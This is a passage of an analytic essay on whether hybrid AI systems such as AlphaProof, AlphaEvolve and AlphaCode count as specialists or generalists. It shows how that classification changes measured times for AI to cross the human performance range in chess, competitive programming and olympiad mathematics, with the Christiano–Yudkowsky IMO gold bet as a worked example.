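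According to a summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, one of the framework's principles is to focus on capabilities, not processes. AlphaProof's use of Lean and tree search therefore doesn't affect its classification, and it counts as narrow because it only proves theorems. The performance levels are harder to apply because they depend on the comparison group. AlphaCode finished ahead of 46% of contest entrants, which is too low for the Competent level, but its rating was higher than those of 72% of active users, which is high enough.

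*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that the framework also treats autonomy as a separate dimension. Needing people to translate problems into Lean should presumably lower a system's autonomy rating but not its generality rating.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object that the framework makes generality a yes-or-no matter. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes their alternative, which has five levels based on the number and diversity of tasks a system masters. Two categories may be too few for AlphaEvolve, which works in many fields but does only one kind of task.

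*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks and colleagues, 2025) sets the standard for AGI at the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult" and gives AI systems the kinds of cognitive test that psychologists give people. AlphaProof couldn't take most of these tests, because its proof network works only on Lean. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which builds on the Levels framework, argues that existing tests miss parts of human cognition and lack solid comparisons with people.

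Chollet (2019) takes a quite different approach in *On the Measure of Intelligence*. He argues that developers can get a system to almost any level of skill at one task by building in enough knowledge or supplying enough training data. Nobody is born knowing chess, so when a person plays it well, we can infer a general ability to learn. We can't infer this about a chess program, because its skill may come from its designers.

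Chollet argues that skill at a task demonstrates intelligence only if the task is itself to learn many new skills. AI researchers sometimes complain that each time a machine masters a task, critics decide that the task never required intelligence. Chollet replies that this complaint confuses the intelligence of the program with that of the researchers who wrote it.

He therefore measures how efficiently a system acquires skills. In simplified form, his measure averages this ratio over a range of tasks:

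$$\frac{\text{skill reached}\times\text{generalization difficulty}}{\text{priors}+\text{experience}}$$

Priors are the knowledge a system starts with, and experience is what it gets from training. Generalization difficulty increases the more a task differs from what the system has already seen. Suppose two systems reach the same skill on equally unfamiliar tasks, and both start with 10 units of priors. If one needs 90 units of experience and the other needs 10, the one that needs 10 scores five times as high.

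AlphaProof's priors would include Lean's automatic tactics, and its experience would include training on 80 million translated statements, so its medal-level score is weak evidence of intelligence in this sense. General models wouldn't necessarily rate higher on this measure, though, because Gemini's experience includes an enormous amount of text.

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) also favours measuring learning, specifically how fast a system adapts to new tasks. It argues that human cognition isn't really general, and that no system with finite resources could meet the Levels framework's standard directly. AlphaZero's few hours of chess training look impressive when judged by adaptation speed, but only if the time engineers spent encoding the game is excluded.

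### Six tests

Applying these definitions properly requires measurements that almost no one has made on hybrid systems. Six narrower questions address much of what the definitions cover, and a reader can usually answer them from a system's paper or documentation.

1. Do the same weights also do unrelated tasks? The description of the underlying model normally settles this.
2. Did the developers train the weights for this task? Academic papers tend to give the training data, while companies often leave it vague.
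3. What does a new domain cost? The cost includes code, data and experts' time as well as training.
4. How much performance is lost without the specialized part? Answering this takes an ablation, an experiment that removes one part of a system and measures the effect.
5. Do people translate the input into a form the system can use?
6. Does a newer general model improve the result without a redesign?

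The table starts with the answers for an ideal generalist. OpenAI's o3, as tested on Codeforces, stands in for general reasoning models.

| System | Same weights do unrelated tasks? | Trained for this task? | Cost of a new domain | Loss without the specialized part | People translate the input? | Newer general model helps? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal generalist | Yes | No | A prompt | Little | No | Yes |
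| AlphaZero | No | Yes | Simulator, encoding, hours or days of training on thousands of chips | Nearly everything without the trained network | Yes, once per game | No, it contains none |
| AlphaGeometry | No | Yes | Formal language, engine, synthetic data, training | From 25 problems to 14 without the language model | Yes | No clear gain; in AlphaGeometry 2, a fine-tuned Gemini did no better than a model trained from scratch |
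| AlphaProof | No | Yes | A checker, millions of problems, training | Everything without the proof network | Yes, at the 2024 IMO | Perhaps, in translating problems and writing variants |
| AlphaCode | No | Yes | Tests, example solutions, fine-tuning | Extra samples hardly help without the example tests | No | Yes, but AlphaCode 2 needed new fine-tuning |
| AlphaEvolve | Yes | None reported | Evaluator and starting program, from hours to months of work | Significantly worse if it can't build on earlier programs | Yes, by writing the evaluator | Probably, since small models alone did worse |
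| Basic Nexus agent | Yes | Not disclosed | A Lean statement within mathematics, a new checker elsewhere | No way to confirm a proof without Lean | Yes, for the Erdős problems | Yes, judging by h1, a similar loop |
| o3 | Yes | Extent not disclosed | A prompt | From 73 problems to about 62 without the learned ranking | No | Yes, it can replace o3 |

### Where the tests disagree

AlphaZero, AlphaGeometry and AlphaProof are specialists by nearly every criterion. AlphaCode is almost as clearly a specialist, although it reads contest problems in ordinary English. The ability to read a question seems to be weak evidence of generality when developers trained the system to answer that kind of question.

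The first and third tests can give opposite results. AlphaEvolve passes the first and AlphaZero fails it. But AlphaZero learned chess in hours, while some experts needed months to get AlphaEvolve's scoring right. This comparison omits the time engineers spent encoding chess, which nobody seems to have recorded. A forecaster who counted only training time would therefore overestimate how general AlphaZero is.

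Shared weights don't rule out special training either. The 2025 version of Gemini Deep Think had extra training in theorem proving, so it fails the second test, but it passes the first because it can still do unrelated work. For many other models, the developers disclose too little to apply the second test.

People's work in translating the input is easy to underestimate. Moalla and colleagues found a volunteer-written Lean version of the Poincaré conjecture, a theorem about three-dimensional shapes, that omitted one hypothesis. Their system disproved this version in a few lines. The conjecture itself is true, so the disproof was useful only for finding the mistake.

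Tsoukalas and colleagues describe a longer exchange over a question from the mathematician Ben Green, who had asked whether two families of functions coincide. The full Nexus agent settled the question for real-valued functions, but Green then explained that he had meant complex-valued ones. Numerical experiments suggested a counterexample, which the team stated in Lean and the agent proved correct. The agent found both proofs by itself, but people had to work out which statement was worth proving.

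The result of the translation test may also depend more on when an experiment took place than on the nature of the system. People translated the 2024 IMO problems by hand, but less than two years later Gemini translated the integer sequence conjectures for Nexus.

The result of the ablation test depends on which part one calls specialized. AlphaGeometry can still solve many problems without its language model, but none without its symbolic engine. In Nexus, AlphaProof and evolution look dispensable, but Lean is also specialized, and the agent needs it. Naming the specialized part before looking at the results would at least stop people from picking the ablation that suits their argument.

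The answers overlap and don't all matter for the same forecast, so adding them up would be a mistake. For predicting whether an ability will spread to other fields, the most important criteria are shared weights and how much work it takes to add a new domain. For predicting next year's results in the same field, it matters more whether a better general model can simply replace the old one.

### The neurosymbolic reading

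Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and a prominent critic of relying on language models alone, sorts these systems by how they are built. He calls them neurosymbolic, meaning they combine neural networks with programs that manipulate symbols using explicit rules. In *AlphaProof, AlphaGeometry, ChatGPT, and why the future of AI is neurosymbolic* (2024), written after the 2024 IMO, he argued that language models can't reliably check their own work, whereas symbolic programs can. He therefore took the silver-medal score as evidence for combining the two. He also called the human translation of the problems "a kind of cheat", because a system that needs people to encode its input isn't autonomous.

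Marcus has since applied the label much more widely. In *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI* (Marcus, 2025), he applies it to general models that call a Python interpreter, such as xAI's Grok 4, which scored much higher with tools than without them on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test. His essay *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM* adds AlphaEvolve and Claude Code. After Claude Code's source leaked, he described a file with 3,167 lines and 486 branch points as classical symbolic programming, and he credits this approach for the product's success.

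Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* (2025) reports on a survey that asked members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence whether neural networks alone would reach human-level intelligence. The vast majority said no, and most of them thought symbolic AI would have to play a large part. Richard Sutton, who wrote "The Bitter Lesson", disagrees and told *Nature* that adding a symbolic, hand-crafted element is "probably a mistake".

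The 2025 IMO result challenges Marcus's position more than Sutton's general principle does. An OpenAI model earned a gold-medal score working in ordinary language without tools, so it must have caught enough of its own errors without a symbolic checker. Marcus could reply that symbolic methods were used during training instead. He suspects that developers run systems of symbolic rules and train their models on the output, and DeepSeek did use programs to check answers during R1's training. If so, symbolic methods contributed to the IMO result, but the result still undercuts his earlier claim that a language model can't check its own work.

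His explanation of Claude Code's success also needs a test. The length of a rules file doesn't show how much the rules contribute. Claude Code and h1 both contain plenty of ordinary code, but h1 made better use of the same models at proving theorems. This is evidence against Claude Code's particular harness, but it doesn't settle whether symbolic tools help, because h1 relies on Lean throughout.

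For a forecaster, the main drawback of the label "neurosymbolic" is its breadth. Marcus quotes Chollet as saying that a language model with a code interpreter is obviously neurosymbolic, and that AlphaGo was too, although the first can work on a huge variety of tasks and AlphaGo only plays Go. In a footnote to *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, Belle and Marcus (2026) acknowledge a related difficulty, leaving open whether adding a Python interpreter counts in the same way as adding a SAT solver, a program that determines whether a logical formula can be true. They also say that neurosymbolic methods are probably necessary for progress but not sufficient. This claim is about how to build AI, and it could be right whether AlphaProof is a specialist or a generalist.

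### Specialists, tool users or a third class

The case for calling hybrids specialists is strongest for the trained systems. The Levels framework puts AlphaGo in its narrow column, and AlphaProof belongs there for the same reasons. Chollet's argument supports this, since the teams used training data and engineering for one field to produce the skill. But AlphaEvolve doesn't fit the specialist label, because Google didn't have to train a new model for each problem. A single class for all hybrids would group AlphaEvolve with systems that can't work outside their own field.

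Moalla and colleagues take the opposite view of the newer provers and call the language models in their h1 loop generalists. Tsoukalas and colleagues likewise see "an ongoing shift from specialized trained systems toward simple agentic loops". The weights that write a Lean proof could also draft a letter, so on this view a general model that uses Lean is still a generalist, just as a mathematician who uses a computer is still a mathematician.

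The best reply is that a general model may have had extensive training in Lean, and the tool does work the model can't do. A mathematician can usually defend a proof without a computer, while a language model's unchecked proof may contain errors that only an expert would notice. This reply has weakened as models have learned to write correct proofs in ordinary language. It still applies to most work outside mathematics and programming, where no program can check the answer.

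*Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) adds a third column, "broad", to the Levels framework, between narrow and general, for systems that handle diverse and complex tasks across several domains. AlphaEvolve would fit there. The paper also proposes specialized generalists, which would have expert skill in some areas on top of broad ability, as a route from the lower levels of AGI to the Expert level.

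A middle class describes these systems better but makes forecasting harder, because it has few members and a short history. Reichenbach's narrowest class has the same lack of statistics. AlphaGeometry could also be wrongly put in the middle class just because it contains a language model, although it has more in common with AlphaZero. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's five levels avoid that mistake by rating each system on the tasks it can do, but they can't make up for the class's short history.

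The last position classifies the components rather than the whole system. Matched-model comparisons already treat the model and the harness separately. In AlphaEvolve, Gemini would count as a generalist and each evaluator as a human-written specialized part. In AlphaProof, the Gemini translator would count as an adapted generalist and the proof network as a specialist.

It is enough for a forecaster to record, in separate series, what the general model achieves in a simple loop and what the complete system achieves. Critics of this approach can point to AlphaGo, where no formula can divide the credit fairly between the network and the search because their gains largely overlap, but a forecaster doesn't need to divide it.

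Leslie Kaelbling, a roboticist at MIT, thinks such arguments are a distraction. She told *Nature* that she is a "magpie" who will use anything that makes her robots better. That is sensible for an engineer, who can try a method and see whether it works, but a forecaster has to choose a reference class before knowing the outcome.

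## How the classification changes measured crossing times

Keeping purpose-built systems and general models in separate series can change a measured crossing time by several years. The best-known crossing times, from AI Impacts, avoid this effect because purpose-built systems determine both the start and end dates.

| Task | Reached beginner level | Reached the top | Crossing time |
|---|---|---|---|
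| Chess | 1957 | 2006 | About 49 years |
| English draughts | About 1956, certainly by the early 1960s | 1994 | About 38 years, and more than 33 |
| Go | Before 1987 | 2017 | More than 30 years |
| StarCraft | 1998 | 2018, but only high professional level | About 21 years |

The start date for chess is uncertain. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) relies on an unsourced chart by the roboticist Hans Moravec, which gives a 1957 program a rating of about 800. Another unsourced chart puts a program above 1,000 in around 1950. The end date also depends on the criterion used. Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, but one match doesn't show which player was stronger overall, so AI Impacts uses 2006, when the program Rybka was rated 2902 and Kasparov 2851. Depending on which dates are used, the crossing took about 40 to 56 years.

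For Go, AI Impacts uses informed guesses, because early programs didn't play in tournaments and had no ratings. *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (Korzekwa, 2020) bases the start date on private conversations with people who write StarCraft programs. The two dates are 20 years apart, not 21. The end date comes from DeepMind's AlphaStar, which beat a professional who seems to have ranked about 13th on that year's circuit, so a full crossing would have taken longer.

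Arthur Samuel showed his draughts program on television in 1956. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020) infers that the program played at beginner level, partly from a report that a demonstration raised IBM's share price. It gives a bound as well as an estimate, which is sensible with evidence this indirect.

An error of a year or two hardly matters when a crossing takes decades. But language models have crossed some ranges in a few years, so the same error can greatly change the measured time.

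### The calculation

For a chosen class of systems, the crossing time is

$$C = t_{\text{top}} - t_{\text{bottom}}$$

where $t_{\text{top}}$ is the date when a system in the class first passes the best human and $t_{\text{bottom}}$ is the date when one first reaches the stated bottom of the range. In the examples that follow, both are dates of public results, since nobody outside a laboratory knows when its systems first had an ability.

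If the earliest recorded system is already well above the bottom, the crossing began earlier and the measured time is a lower bound. It is also a lower bound if no system has passed the top yet, because the crossing isn't finished.

Sometimes there is no date for when AI reached the bottom of the human range. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* starts the crossing for limit hold 'em poker at "better than average" in 1997, because developers tested their programs almost entirely against professionals and other programs, and ends it 18 years later. The same project counts four years for ImageNet, from twice the human error rate to half of it. AI Impacts used different endpoints and counted three.

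The measured crossing dates also depend on test conditions, such as the time limit. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison from Stanford's 2025 AI Index in which AI agents scored about four times as high as human experts when both had two hours, but the humans scored twice as high when both had 32 hours. In StarCraft, AlphaStar looks better if it can give commands faster than a person can.

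Allowing more submissions per problem can make the measured crossing date earlier. OpenAI's o1-ioi passed the gold threshold on the 2024 informatics olympiad with 10,000 submissions per problem, but OpenAI didn't report a gold-level score under the contest's limit of 50 until it published o3's results in February 2025.

*Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025) quotes an analogy that the mathematician Terence Tao used to make the general point. In Tao's analogy, a team leader gives IMO contestants several days per problem, rewrites the questions, lets them work together and submits only their best solutions. A team that might not always reach bronze under normal conditions could then win gold reliably.

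### Competitive programming, three ways

In this example, the bottom is the 10th percentile of Codeforces users and the top is the best human finalist in the algorithm division of AtCoder's World Tour Finals. The first row covers systems trained for programming contests, and the second covers general models, including those with a simple harness.

| Class | Reached the bottom | Passed the top | Crossing time |
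|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists and hybrids | By March 2022 (AlphaCode) | No public result by August 2026 | More than 4 years |
| General models | By September 2024 (GPT-4o) | 2026 (OpenAI's system) | At least 1 year |
| Best system of any kind | By March 2022 (AlphaCode) | 2026 (OpenAI's system) | At least 4 years |

All three figures are lower bounds. AlphaCode was already at the 72nd percentile of active users when Li and colleagues reported its results, so an earlier program may have passed the 10th percentile. GPT-4o was at the 11th percentile, just above that threshold, but OpenAI first published its rating in September 2024 alongside those of newer models, and an older general model may have passed the threshold earlier. NVIDIA's specialized system beat every contestant at the 2026 informatics olympiad, but the contestants were school students, not the world's best programmers.

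The last row starts with a specialist and ends with a general model. A forecaster who used that row's four years to predict how quickly general models will master another skill could greatly overestimate the time needed. Estimating the size of that error would require a firmer date for when general models reached the bottom.

The start of the crossing can be dated more precisely if the lower bound is raised to the median contest entrant. AlphaCode was just below that level in March 2022, and AlphaCode 2 was well above it by December 2023. The best system of any kind therefore took between two and four and a half years to get from the median to the top.

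Lowering the top of the range also has a large effect on the measured crossing time. An ensemble of OpenAI's general models beat every university team at the ICPC World Finals in September 2025, a year after OpenAI first published GPT-4o's rating.

The result also depends on whether the 2026 winner, which had a small harness, counts as a hybrid. If it does, the first row gains an end date and the second row loses its only end date.

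### Olympiad mathematics, three ways

At the IMO, the bottom of the range is one complete solution, which earns a contestant an honourable mention, and the top is complete solutions to all six problems. Nobody can score higher, so matching the best contestants has to count as passing them.

| Class | Reached the bottom | Reached the top | Crossing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists and hybrids | By 2024 (AlphaGeometry) | Not by the 2025 contest | More than 1 year |
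| General models | By mid-2025 | 2026 (GPT-5.6 Sol in h1) | At least 1 year |
| Best system of any kind | By 2024 (AlphaGeometry) | 2026 (GPT-5.6 Sol in h1) | At least 2 years |

Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities*, written before the 2025 contest, provides the starting point for general models. It says that solving one or two problems would show no progress for language models, so they must already have reached the bottom of the range. Among specialists, Harmonic's prover solved five of the six problems in 2025. The general models and the systems that followed AlphaProof all struggled with the last problem.

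General models have an end date only if the contest's time limit is ignored. The models that kept to the limit in 2025 missed the sixth problem, and GPT-5.6 Sol had no time limit in 2026. GPT-5.6 Sol also used Lean to check its proofs, so it would count as a hybrid under a strict definition, and general models without a verifier would then have no end date.

For specialist systems, the start date is the weak point in the measured crossing time. Wu's method dates from the 1970s and can solve many olympiad geometry problems on a laptop. If it counts as a specialist system, slow computers may be the only reason specialists didn't reach the bottom of the range decades ago, and their crossing would look much more like the one in chess.

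### Jumps and plateaus in a joined series

Combining two steady trends can make progress seem to accelerate. In an invented example, a specialist system gains 5 points a year and general models gain 20.

| Year | Specialist | General model | Best of either |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 10 | 50 |
| 1 | 55 | 30 | 55 |
| 2 | 60 | 50 | 60 |
| 3 | 65 | 70 | 70 |
| 4 | 70 | 90 | 90 |

The best score rises by 5, 5, 10 and then 20 points, although each class improves at a constant rate. The gains grow because the higher of any two straight lines can only bend upward where they cross.

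A series can also seem to stall if it switches from a specialist to a general model at about the same level. AlphaCode had an estimated Codeforces rating of 1238 in 2022, and OpenAI reported 1258 for o1-preview in 2024. Joining those two ratings suggests a gain of 20 points in about two and a half years. But in the same OpenAI results, GPT-4o had 808 and o1 had 1673, so general models were improving quickly.

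In the olympiad results, the best score similarly hides how much general models improved. From 2024 to 2025, the best system went from solving four problems to five, while general models went from one or two to five.

Even the increase from four solved problems to five isn't clear evidence of greater ability. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) uses difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the US team. AlphaProof solved a problem rated 40 in 2024. In 2025, the general models solved five problems rated 25 or less but not the sixth, which was rated 50. Because no 2025 problem was rated between 25 and 50, the results couldn't show whether the general models had caught up with AlphaProof on hard problems.

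Published charts sometimes mix the classes too. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) plots benchmark results from 1998 to 2024 on one chart, with a note that some of the earlier results come from models that weren't general-purpose. Even with this note, a reader who measures the slopes could mistake a change in the kind of system for faster progress.

### The bet on an olympiad gold medal

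Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who expected fairly gradual progress, and Eliezer Yudkowsky looked for a forecast they disagreed on. Christiano (2022) recorded their forecasts in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. He gave an 8% chance that an AI would win IMO gold by 2025, and Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. Christiano also gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem in one of those contests.

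He later set out detailed terms on the Manifold prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. The AI had 4.5 hours for each day's problems and received no partial credit. People could translate the problems into a formal language if the translation gave no real help. A system writing in ordinary language could generate many proofs but had to choose one to submit. Developers couldn't adjust the system after seeing the problems, or run a hundred systems and report the one that won.

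These terms excluded AlphaProof's 2024 result on two grounds, since the system scored one point short of gold and took up to three days per problem. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* notes that prediction markets had implied a gold medal was unlikely in 2025. The Manifold market resolved to yes after OpenAI and Google announced their results, and according to a comment on the original post, Christiano confirmed the outcome.

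His forecast about the hardest problem held up better. He normally counted Problem 6 as the hardest, but he used Problem 3 if Problem 3 was combinatorics and Problem 6 was algebra. This was the case in 2024, so AlphaProof's solution to Problem 6 wouldn't have counted even if AlphaProof had finished within the time limit. In 2025, neither general model solved Problem 6.

Christiano proposed to score the gold forecast in bits. Yudkowsky had given the outcome twice the probability, so he gained

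$$\log_2\frac{0.16}{0.08} = 1 \text{ bit}$$

If no AI had won gold, Christiano would have gained $\log_2(0.92/0.84)$, or about 0.13 bits. Taken literally, one bit means that an observer who had trusted both men equally should now give Yudkowsky's view twice the weight of Christiano's. Christiano agreed that this was too large a shift, since neither of them had thought about the question very carefully.

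The bet was only a weak test of their wider views. Yudkowsky thought the future was harder to predict and spread his probabilities more widely, but at 16% he still considered gold unlikely. He said they had settled on the olympiad after he listed events that seemed more likely on Christiano's view than on his own, such as the world economy doubling within four years before AI ended the world. Christiano warned in advance that a gold medal would be little evidence about whether progress is continuous in crowded fields, because so little had been invested in theorem proving.

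He said that if he lost, he would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%, and his probability of a very rapid takeoff from 30% to 50%. The second increase assumed that a gold medal would show that engineering effort mattered more than the smooth scaling of models.

That reasoning fits a purpose-built prover. Christiano had mainly worried that such a prover would win in a year with a low gold threshold, and he thought a language model was very unlikely to solve hard combinatorics problems. But general models won the medal, which makes the second change harder to justify. The bet was only about whether "an AI" could win gold, so it would resolve the same way for either kind of system.

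### Crossing times for foundation models

AI Impacts' index page, *Range of human performance*, lists four games and the diagnosis of an eye disease, but no task for language models. Other researchers have begun to cover such tasks.

General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* puts people and models on one scale. It builds on a method that estimates each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty from a large table of scores, and adds groups of people to the table as if they were models.

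| Human group | Date when the best models reached it |
|---|---|
| Average human | December 2022 |
| Skilled generalist | February 2024 |
| Domain expert | May 2025 |
| Top performer | October 2027 (forecast) |

If the forecast is right, general models will take just under five years to go from average to top human performance on technical and scientific benchmarks. This crossing time follows one class of system, but it is based on very little human data. The top level comes from two scores, one of them from a three-time IMO gold medallist. The researchers also removed eight benchmarks that are easy for people and hard for AI. With those included, average humans ranked above domain experts, because the experts had mostly taken difficult science tests.

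The lab's follow-up, *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), replaces the single scale with four skills. By late August 2026, the best models had probably passed every human group in scientific knowledge and reasoning. On long agentic tasks, they were only just reaching the level of skilled generalists. On abstract puzzles, they were still behind experts and on course to pass top performers in mid-2028. But people had filled in only 6% of the table of scores, and four of the ten runs of the analysis placed the human groups differently, which moved some dates by years.

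The science result also has no usable starting point for measuring a crossing time. Every model since 2023 scores above the human groups on that skill. On GPQA Diamond, a four-option science test, skilled people from other fields scored 22%, below the 25% expected from random guessing, so a model could pass them without knowing any science.

Margondai and colleagues find that models have repeatedly gone from well below expert level to matching or exceeding experts in one to two years. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives 18 months for matching PhD-level experts on certain reasoning and programming tasks. Neither period starts at beginner level, so comparing them with the 49 years for chess does not show that crossings have become 25 times faster.

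A narrow crossing may also be weak evidence of general ability. A commenter on Christiano's post, who had served on the jury of another mathematics contest, gave the 2015 IMO as an example. A system with separate tools for geometry and for certain kinds of equation, plus a solution to one easy combinatorics problem, might have earned 35 points while being unable to solve the hardest problem. Epoch AI similarly concluded that the 2025 gold medals mainly showed greater reliability, because publicly known systems could already solve problems of about that difficulty.

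The objection is weaker when the same weights cross many ranges. Margondai and colleagues point to the breadth of recent results, from graduate-level science to competition mathematics, which no collection of chess and Go programs could match. But they also cite the 2026 AI Index's finding that robots succeed at only 12% of real household tasks. A commenter on the Policy Lab's first post objected to its labels for a similar reason, observing that average humans, skilled generalists and domain experts are all still employable. The Policy Lab researchers replied that their results cover only closed-ended benchmark tasks, which leave out the ambiguity, social context and long stretches of work that most jobs involve.
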